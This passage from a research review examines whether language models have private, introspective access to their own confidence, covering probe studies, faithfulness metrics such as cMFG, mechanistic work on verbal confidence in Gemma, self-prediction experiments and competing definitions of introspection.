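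Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the end of the question, before any answer. One probe used the target's own hidden states, and the other used those of a different model given the same question.

On the full sets of factual questions, probes on Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states predicted those models' correctness no better than probes on another model's hidden states. Gemma's own probe did have an advantage, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness. Its advantage may therefore have come from better representations in general.

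Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss private information because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. An outside model's hidden states might contain private information about whether that model will succeed, and a probe can use this information to predict whether the target model will succeed.

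Suppose the results on 100 questions are as follows.

| | Outside model right | Outside model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 55 | 10 |
| Target wrong | 10 | 25 |

The outside model's hidden states could show perfectly whether the outside model itself will be right, but contain nothing about the target. A probe on those states could then predict that the target will be right whenever the outside model will be. It would be correct on 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.78. If a probe on the target's own states also scored 0.78, someone might conclude that neither model had private information, even though both had some.

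Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, although they trained them on all the questions. In this test, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for all three target models, and none on maths.

That 5% is easy to misread as 5 points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the target's own probe closes:

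share = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) ÷ (1 − outside AUROC)

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the target's own probe scores 0.525, the share is 5% but the difference is only 0.025. We can also work out the AUROCs from the reported difference and share. The table gives them for TriviaQA, using results averaged over layers from an analysis that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside model.

| Target | Difference in AUROC | Share of distance closed | Outside probe (calculated) | Own probe (calculated) |
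|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.034 | 6.8% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 3.5% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 3.4% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The difference was between 0.015 and 0.034 across the three factual sets and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. The target's own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, while the probes for Gemma and Qwen scored about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA set. So most of what a probe normally detects doesn't help when two models disagree.

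Averaging over layers may understate the signal, because the difference was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the model retrieving facts from memory as it processes the question. At the best layers, the differences were 0.03 to 0.08, and own probes scored roughly 0.53 to 0.59. These results are better evidence of a real signal, although choosing the best layer also tends to favour lucky results.

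### Does the disagreement test remove the outside model's advantage or reverse it?

The disagreement test makes the outside model's own success a misleading guide to the target's, although the study's project page describes the test as eliminating this proxy. In the example with 100 questions, the test keeps only the 20 where the models got different results, so the target is right on exactly the questions that the outside model gets wrong. A probe that uses the outside model's success as a guide is now wrong on all 20, and its AUROC is 0. If the test had only removed the proxy, the AUROC would be 0.5.

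A weak proxy has the same problem. Suppose that on these 20 questions the outside model's hidden states predict its own success with an AUROC of 0.55, and therefore the target's success with an AUROC of 0.45. The target's own probe could score 0.50, no better than guessing, and still lead by 0.05. If both models had equally good private signals, the target's own probe would score 0.55 and lead by 0.10, twice what the target's signal really contributes.

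Ashuach and colleagues recognise this reversal as a problem for training, so they didn't train the probes on disagreements alone, where a probe could have simply learned to invert the outside model's signal. But a probe trained on all the questions learns to treat the outside model's success as a sign that the model being judged is also correct, and this counts against the probe when it is tested on disagreements.

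In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that questions near the limit of a model's ability might change the hidden states in ways that favour the target's own probe. They reply that harder questions should affect both probes about equally, but the outside probes got much worse and the target's own probes kept an advantage. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the reversal, under which we would also expect the outside probes to lose more.

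The reversal seems weak in practice. The outside probes scored between about 0.48 and 0.56 on the factual sets, and a strong reversal would have put them well below 0.5. But on TriviaQA, Llama's own probe scored about 0.50 and the outside probe scored slightly lower, so the reversal could explain the whole difference between them. For Qwen, both probes scored above 0.5, so the reversal is a less natural explanation.

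A fairer test would use the same number of questions from each of the four groups in the table of 100. With ten from each, the outside model would be right on half of the questions the target gets right and half of those the target gets wrong. The outside model's correctness would then not predict the target's, and a probe that relied on it would score 0.5. Another option is to choose questions where the target disagrees with one model, then use the hidden states of a third model that played no part in the choice.

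Even with these problems, the differences on factual questions are some evidence of private information. The reversal could produce them only if the outside model's hidden states contained a signal about its own success that doesn't apply to the target. Each of the three models served as the outside model for the others, so under either explanation, at least some models have a signal of their own. The reversal mainly makes it hard to tell how large the signal is and which model has it.

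### Why the result is different for maths

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the outside probes scored 0.004 to 0.011 higher than the targets' own probes on problems where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, they scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher in the best-layer results, but each pair of models disagreed on at most 216 problems, so these large differences are uncertain.

The target's own probe had no advantage on maths, where the models agreed on about 75% of the problems. This counts against the idea that the disagreement test automatically favours that probe. It doesn't rule out the reversal on factual questions, though, because a reversal needs a signal in the outside model's hidden states about that model's own success, and there may be no such signal for maths.

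That signal might be missing because the probes read the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model writes up to 2,048 tokens of working. When someone asks for the date of an album's certification, the model may already have retrieved the date or failed to by then. But it may not yet be settled whether the model will make a mistake in the sixth step of a calculation. The result for maths therefore shows little about what a model could detect after it has done the working.

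Ashuach and colleagues suggest instead that success in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can recognise. Both explanations could be true. The disagreement test also seems to have affected the targets' own probes on maths. The reported figures imply that Llama's probe on MATH scored only about 0.4, which is worse than guessing, so features that normally go with right answers went with wrong ones on these problems. That could happen if the outside model usually solves the easier problems, because the problems that only Llama solves would then be mostly hard.

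### Information in a model and information it can report

The disagreement results support a limited version of the second of the four claims, that a model contains information specific to it about whether it will recall a fact. They don't support the third, that the model can use or report this information, because a separate probe made the predictions. Ashuach and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. To test whether the signal affects what the model does, they suggest changing the hidden states along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's accuracy changes.

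The experiments by Xiao and colleagues come closer to testing a model's own report, because the fine-tuned model had to say whether it would be right and could use anything in its hidden states to do so. Its advantage over another model was about 0.01. The signal that Ashuach and colleagues found appears mainly on the factual questions where models disagree, which are about a fifth of all the factual questions. A signal of that size would be hard to detect on MMLU, which Xiao and colleagues used, because it mixes factual questions with maths and other reasoning. Neither study trained a model to predict its own success and then tested it on the factual questions where another model got a different result.

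## Does the confidence a model states match the spread of its own answers?

If a model has access to its answer distribution, it should sound more certain of answers it would nearly always repeat than of answers it would often contradict. Researchers use the term "faithful calibration" for this match between how certain a model sounds and how consistent its answers are. A model that always gives the same wrong date for an album is faithfully calibrated if it sounds certain of that date.

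### Comparing words with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score this. They split a response into assertions and give each assertion two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the assertion is to be true, judging only from the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the assertion. A language model extracts the assertions, rates their decisiveness and looks for contradictions. The score for the response is

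faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average runs over its assertions. Suppose a model replies "I think it was October 23, 2018", and a reader takes "I think" to mean about 60%. If 30% of the new samples give another date, the confidence is 0.7 and the faithfulness is 0.9. The flat reply "It was October 23, 2018" has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is only 0.7.

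A simple average of faithfulness over many questions would give a high score to a model whose answers rarely vary. A model that always sounds certain and has an average confidence of 0.9 would also have an average faithfulness of 0.9, although its wording carries no information. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages across the bins. The model that always sounds certain scores close to 0 in the lowest bin and close to 1 in the highest, so its cMFG is about 0.5.

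A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, but models with other uninformative wording habits score higher. Researchers usually treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, describes it as the worst case, in which the two are completely uncorrelated. The table shows the formula's results when every bin contains answers.

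| How the model words its answers | cMFG (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 |
| Always sounds 80% sure | 0.66 |
| Sounds anywhere from 0% to 100% sure, at random | 0.67 |
| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.75 |
| Always sounds exactly as sure as its agreement | 1.00 |

A model could therefore raise its score from 0.50 to 0.66 by adding "probably" to every answer. A score below 0.75 doesn't by itself show that the wording follows the model's confidence at all.

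### How faithful current models are

With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study never hedged, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge uncertain answers mostly made little difference. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on a set of questions that covers many obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence in two of the best-scoring combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the models hedging more in general.

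Later figures are similar. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts leading models between 0.5 and 0.7 but gives no data for that range. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. The models' average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 with no instruction to express uncertainty, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. Across datasets, average decisiveness was clearly correlated with average confidence for only two of the models.

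The paper's method, also called MetaFaith, uses one language model to write instructions that tell another to reflect on its confidence. The method raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred answers produced with it in 83% of comparisons.

The averages below 0.5 are odd because these models mostly sounded certain, and a model that always sounds certain should score about 0.5. Some bins may have contained few or no answers. It may also matter that Liu and colleagues collected the comparison answers with beam search, which looks for the most likely texts instead of drawing texts at random. A date with a 95% probability might fill only a few of the 20 places in such a list, so this method could understate how often a model would repeat its answer.

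Rating how confident the wording sounds is also difficult. Liu and colleagues applied the 2024 study's rating method to 300 short answers and found that its ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own method.

### Hedges on the model's own terms

Even if a model writes "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", its wording is informative as long as it always uses "perhaps" at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged a model's confidence across the sentences in which it used that phrase, again measuring confidence by agreement among samples.

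Different phrases had similar average confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, even though confidence within a task generally ranged from 0 to 1. The same phrase also stood for different levels of confidence on different tasks, and for most models the level was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate.

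The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, looked more stable. But much of that stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan ranked only the actual hedges, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these two models, the presence of a hedge was a more reliable signal than its wording.

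### Is agreement the right yardstick?

These studies all assume that agreement among samples measures the model's "intrinsic" confidence. The assumption matters for the faithfulness formula, which compares decisiveness, a reader's estimate of the probability that the assertion is true, with confidence, the rate at which the model would repeat it. The two should be equal only if the model is calibrated, and post-trained models often aren't.

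Suppose a model gives September 14 in every sample, but its hidden states contain some sign that the date is wrong. The reply "I'm not sure, but perhaps September 14" would serve the user best, but it would get a low faithfulness score because no sample contradicts the date. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues avoid this conflict by defining "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. That definition is consistent, but most people would take the phrase to mean that the answer is probably right.

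In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three measures of confidence to the same written reasoning to test how much the choice of measure matters. The first combines hidden states with token probabilities, and the second uses token probabilities alone. The third samples ten continuations at each of up to 20 steps in the reasoning and counts how many are consistent with the step the model originally wrote.

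The table gives the faithfulness scores of two models, averaged over five datasets. It also gives the rank correlation between each step's decisiveness and the model's confidence in that step, averaged over models, prompts and tasks.

| Measure of confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
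| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Resampled steps | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The choice of measure changes which model looks more faithful. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary cMFG, because they average only over the range of confidence that each model uses. They also depend on arbitrary scales. The measure based on token probabilities, for example, divides an average of log probabilities by 8 and caps the result at 1, so a value of 0.8 doesn't represent an 80% probability. The rank correlations don't depend on scale, but they also vary with the measure. For whole reasoning traces, the correlation was 0.63 with token probabilities and 0.10 with resampling.

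A reasoning model might take a different next step and still reach the same answer, so varied continuations needn't reflect doubt. The 0.10 therefore doesn't show that the models misreport their confidence. The results for ordinary models were different. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that measures other than sampling agreement matched the wording poorly, so they left those measures out of their main experiments.

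Training can make a model sound more cautious without making it less confident. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence measured from hidden states and token probabilities rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The fine-tuned model wrote more hesitations and corrections and had a lower faithfulness score. Prompts that had helped ordinary models, including one from *MetaFaith*, produced an average change in faithfulness of about zero in reasoning models.

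Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the whole mismatch. If a model's wording and the agreement among its answers both predicted correctness well, they would tend to be correlated whatever scales researchers used. Liu and Cohan also found little difference between phrases without relying on how people read them. The evidence suggests that hedges carry little of the information in the answer distribution. It doesn't show that models lack this information, because post-training may have taught them to sound certain regardless.

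### How a model produces a stated confidence

When someone asks a model how sure it is, the model might work out its confidence at that moment, or it might retrieve an estimate it formed while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with TriviaQA questions. Each prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, and then a request to choose a confidence level such as "almost certain".

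A model's hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the line break right after the answer can't reflect the later request for a confidence level. If changing that hidden state changes the stated confidence, some of the relevant information must already be there.

The researchers found a direction that separates hidden states for high-confidence answers from those for low-confidence ones. They then steered the model by pushing the hidden state at a single token along this direction. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before Gemma states its confidence, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's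 first word.

In a patching experiment, replacing Gemma's representation of the answer with an average taken from other questions lowered its stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence. Inserting the line break's hidden state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered Gemma's confidence, while a swap between two high-confidence questions had little effect. This suggests that the line break holds information about confidence and not just details of the answer.

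To trace where the information goes, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 9.

| Attention blocked | Stated numbers that changed, at most |
|---|---|
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% |
| From the final colon to the line break | about 21% |
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control |

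The first of these effects appeared in earlier layers than the second, so information about confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma stores its confidence automatically and retrieves it on request. They found that the line break plays a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in a reasoning model.

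The line break is unlikely to be the information's only route to the colon, since blocking the colon's attention to it left most of the stated numbers unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, this block had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the hundred or more tokens between the two. Those tokens can also attend to the question and answer, so the model might still do some of the evaluation after the request.

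Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. A separate analysis in the same paper gives about 75% for the line break and 20% for the last token before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, rather than basing its confidence on how readily it produced the answer.

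But the additional variation may not be useful information. Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Some of what the hidden state adds could be bias, such as higher confidence on familiar topics.

This mechanism is also a reason to expect stated confidence to differ from sampling agreement. The hidden state at the line break depends only on the text so far, so it would be the same if a person had typed the same answer in the same place. A confidence estimate formed there is a judgement of one answer and doesn't require information about the other answers the model might have given. It could still match the answer distribution if Gemma rates an answer as plausible whenever it would be likely to write it, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether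 the process is introspection in a strong sense.

### When probes do better than the stated confidence

Even if stated confidence comes from hidden states, it can leave out much of what they contain. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. The entropy of its first token had an AUROC of 0.70, and probes on its hidden states ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

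Cacioli cites one possible explanation from Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's hidden states encode both how likely it is to be right and how confident it will say it is, but in unrelated directions. A model could then contain a good signal of its errors that has little influence on the confidence it states.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a similar gap in a model that forecasts real events from news articles. Probes on its hidden states during reasoning were substantially better calibrated than the confidence it stated. The same was true of two general-purpose GLM models. (Some of the researchers work for Eternis, the company that makes the forecasting model.)

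The probes also responded to changes that didn't appear in the written reasoning. The researchers removed articles from the prompt and measured how much the forecast changed. The size of this change correlated at 0.57 with the change in the probe's activations, but at only 0.22 with the change in the written reasoning.

However, comparisons of calibration favour the probes because the GLM probes, like Pinocchio, learned from marked answers. Their 11,835 marked answers show how often the models are right on average. Knowing that average can't explain the gap in Gemma 3 4B, because that gap is in AUROC. But Cacioli's probes also learned from 2,000 marked answers, and may have picked up which kinds of question Gemma tends to get wrong.

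### Training models to report their own consistency

Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that faithful wording is achievable in principle, because a model would only need to detect its own confidence, which is computable from its weights, rather than know whether its answer is true. But a number that can be computed from the weights isn't necessarily available to the model as it writes, especially if it reasons step by step before answering.

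*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes the direct approach of fine-tuning a model on answers that already contain suitable hedges. This is difficult because, as Yona and colleagues point out, the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. A fixed "I don't know" example teaches the model to give that answer even if it knows the fact or has since learned it.

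Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a percentage. For each of 2,000 questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers at temperature 0.7 and set a target confidence, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all were. Despite the paper's title, the target depends on how many answers were right, not how many agreed with each other, so setting it requires an answer key, as training for P(IK) does.

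Cacioli registered the plan publicly before collecting the results. It included a rule to train only on questions where Gemma's most common answer was right. The plan failed. On new questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The rule left 1,107 training questions, the great majority with a target confidence of 95%, so Gemma could fit nearly all of them by always stating high confidence.

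After seeing this result, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control trained with targets shuffled between questions scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own target. But the trained model stated either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Accuracy again dropped by more than seven points. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. These results come from one model and one random seed, and Cacioli hadn't registered the second version in advance.

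The shuffled control shows that Gemma learned something from its record of right and wrong answers, but it doesn't show that Gemma learned to read its own state. A different model trained on the same questions and targets might predict Gemma's errors equally well, as other models nearly did in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, but Cacioli didn't test this.

The training may instead have connected information already in Gemma's hidden states to the words it writes. But the trained model, like the probes, could have relied on cues in the question. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might simply learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. On present evidence, the safer reading is that the training gave Gemma a new way to predict its errors, which may or may not use information that only Gemma has.

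One could test this by teaching the trained model new facts without training its confidence any further. Suppose it states 5% confidence on the album question and then learns the correct date. If its stated confidence rises to 95%, it reflects what the model knows now. If it stays at 5%, the model has only learned which questions it used to get wrong.

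## When does a confidence report count as introspection?

Suppose a model says it is 70% sure that Carrie Underwood's *Cry Pretty* went Gold on October 23, and it gives that date in 70% of repeated samples. The model could have arrived at its number in several ways. It might have written out ten answers in a scratchpad and counted them. It might have recognised Underwood's name and stated the confidence it usually states about famous singers. Or the number might have come from a hidden state that tracked how likely each date was. Researchers disagree about which of these would be introspection.

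### Three standards

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan (2025) proposed the most permissive standard. On their "lightweight" definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the description. The scratchpad meets this standard because the model's answer distribution produced the ten answers, which in turn produced the 70%.

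Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to involve a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

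The scratchpad fails this test because a user can ask the model ten times and count the answers with the same amount of computation, as a consistency-based estimator does. A report of 70% would much more plausibly count as introspection if the model gave it straight away and it was as accurate as a user's estimate from ten runs.

The standard has to limit computation because someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could work out anything about a model. But the limit makes the standard hard to apply to confidence. Pinocchio, the external estimator with 8 billion parameters, reads a response once, which takes less computation than running a much larger target model. A target therefore has to beat Pinocchio to meet the standard, unless Pinocchio's training on marked answers counts as special knowledge and excludes it from the comparison. The targets' stated confidence was far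 worse than Pinocchio's estimates.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require privileged access and also require that the report come from a representation about another of the model's representations, with content such as "my answer was produced by guessing". They compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A language model always uses its hidden states, even when it decides whether a film review is positive, which nobody considers introspection.

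The table applies the three standards to different ways of arriving at 70%.

| Source of the 70% | Comşa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model counts ten written answers | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A hidden state sets both the date and the number | Passes | Passes if no outsider does as well as cheaply | Not enough |
| The model represents how likely it is to repeat the date, and reports that | Passes | Passes if no outsider does as well as cheaply | Passes |

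The strictest standard may not be the right one. Singh and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds. According to Alex Byrne, for example, people can answer "do I believe it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining. On that view, a model that answers "are you sure it was October 23?" by thinking about when the album went Gold is doing roughly what a person does. Singh and colleagues criticize a stronger claim, that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own hidden states.

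### The temperature test

Comşa and Shanahan's main example was a model reporting its own sampling temperature. They asked Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then say, based on that sentence, whether their temperature was high or low. They counted one apparently correct report as a valid example of introspection.

Song and colleagues suspected that the models were only judging how creative the sentence was. They repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 runs per model.

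All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often after sentences about fictional creatures than after sentences about elephants.

A second experiment tested for privileged access. Song and colleagues kept the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three kinds of judgement:

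- **Self-reflection:** the model that wrote the sentence judges its temperature in the same reply.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model sees the request and the sentence in a new conversation and judges the temperature.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model sees the request and the sentence and judges the temperature.

Self-reflection and prediction were no more accurate than chance, and self-reflection was no more accurate than another model's judgement. So the models did not reliably meet even the lightweight standard, which also requires the description to be accurate.

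A model can't easily know its temperature, because the sampling software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities. The model can infer it only from the words that the software picks. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. The second word appears in about 1% of runs at temperature 0.5 and 25% of runs at temperature 2, so its appearance favours the higher temperature by about 20 to 1. The model that wrote the sentence has the right probabilities for this calculation, while a different model has only its own. Self-reflection could therefore have had an advantage, but the models showed no sign of one.

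The result is weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because when every judge performs at chance, comparing them can't reveal a small difference in the information they have.

The sampling temperature limits what a confidence report could mean, because it changes the share of runs that give October 23. If the model can't detect the temperature, it can't determine how often it will give that date. At best, it can report the distribution at an assumed temperature.

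### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict how they would respond to a given prompt, which depends on their own computation. One question was what the second character of the model's response would be if someone gave it the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. If the model would have answered "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The model had to reply without reasoning step by step.

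Without training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested all the models on types of task that were not in the training data.

| Target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
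|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

The self-advantage, averaged over the two directions as before, is nearly 15 percentage points. For predictions of correctness, the same calculation gave a difference in AUROC of about 0.01. With more training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, so the gap remained. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

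One of their follow-up tests resembles the album case. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of its predictions. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a task about lists of animals, Llama's predictions were off by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after. GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, was off by 21.3.

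The training examples were generated at temperature 0, so they contained no information about how often Llama would give other answers. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report something about its own answer distribution. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties, although GPT-4o did well on several.

In another test, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. The fine-tuning data included no questions about what it would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they weren't just a memory of the earlier training.

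Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The question contains the original prompt, so the model can begin to compute its answer and then work out the second character of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, for example when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. The skill also didn't transfer consistently to other tests of self-knowledge.

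Self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but Singh and colleagues note that it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. It may not meet the standard of Song and colleagues either, although they cite the study as evidence of privileged access. A user who wants the second character of Llama's answer can run the prompt and read the character from the output, which takes no more computation than asking Llama for a prediction and is far more reliable. This doesn't work for confidence, because a single run gives an answer but doesn't show whether it is right or how often the model would repeat it.

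### Predicting one's own tendencies

Self-prediction has done much worse when the target is a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models on nine evaluations. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose only from 0.04 to 0.24 when the models were given the exact test questions instead of a bare description. When they were given the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, the correlation with their own behaviour was 0.28. So the models' self-predictions seem to come from a general picture of how AI systems behave.

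This result counts for less where models behave alike, as on the capability evaluation, where only about 4% of the variation was model-specific. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that share as

share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If the other models' average reaches 98% of that limit, the share is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. A model with perfect knowledge of everything peculiar to it could then improve on the other models' average only from 98% of the limit to 100%, a gain that a study could easily miss.

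The models differed much more on two evaluations built on τ²-bench, which tests conversational agents, so a null result there would be more informative. The table gives correlations with the target model's behaviour when the models saw the exact test questions or, for the agent tasks, the opening situation.

| Evaluation | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models asked about themselves |
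|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| τ²-bench, first evaluation | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| τ²-bench, second evaluation | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| All nine evaluations | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On the τ²-bench evaluations, a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general. This does not show self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour just as well or better. Behaviour on these tasks is also hard for anyone to predict, because a long interaction follows the opening situation.

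The estimate of 0.04 describes average success by subject, so it doesn't apply directly to confidence in a single answer. Averaging hides many differences between models. Two models might each get 70% of questions about music right but miss different ones. On the factual questions that Ashuach and colleagues used, pairs of models got different results about a fifth of the time, which leaves more for a model to know about itself.

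Two other studies from 2026 tested whether models can explain their own decisions, and they got opposite results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and then explain them. Other models used the explanations to predict what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient. The study then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision.

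An explanation's score was the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that it provided. Models' own explanations scored higher than those from outside explainers in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. Most of the models could have drawn on their own reasoning traces, which the outside explainers didn't have. The Gemma models don't produce them, so their smaller advantage is better evidence of introspection.

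Even that advantage needn't come from the model inspecting its own decisions. A model that relies heavily on a patient's age when making diagnoses may mention age whenever it explains one, including someone else's. Its explanations would then fit its own decisions best without the model having any access to how it made a particular decision.

*Would this change your answer?* asked models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data showing whether such edits changed their own behaviour and each other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own.

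Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that fits most of these results. A model computes its answer to a prompt as it processes that prompt, so fine-tuning can connect the answer to a report. But no single run contains a rate over many prompts. The same could be true of an edit's effect, which depends on how the model would process a prompt it hasn't been given. If this is right, confidence in a short factual answer is a more promising subject for introspection than most of what these studies tested, because one run may contain all the relevant information.

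### Cues in the question

Even a report about a single run can be correct because of the input alone. Singh and colleagues found this problem in two studies that had claimed evidence of introspection.

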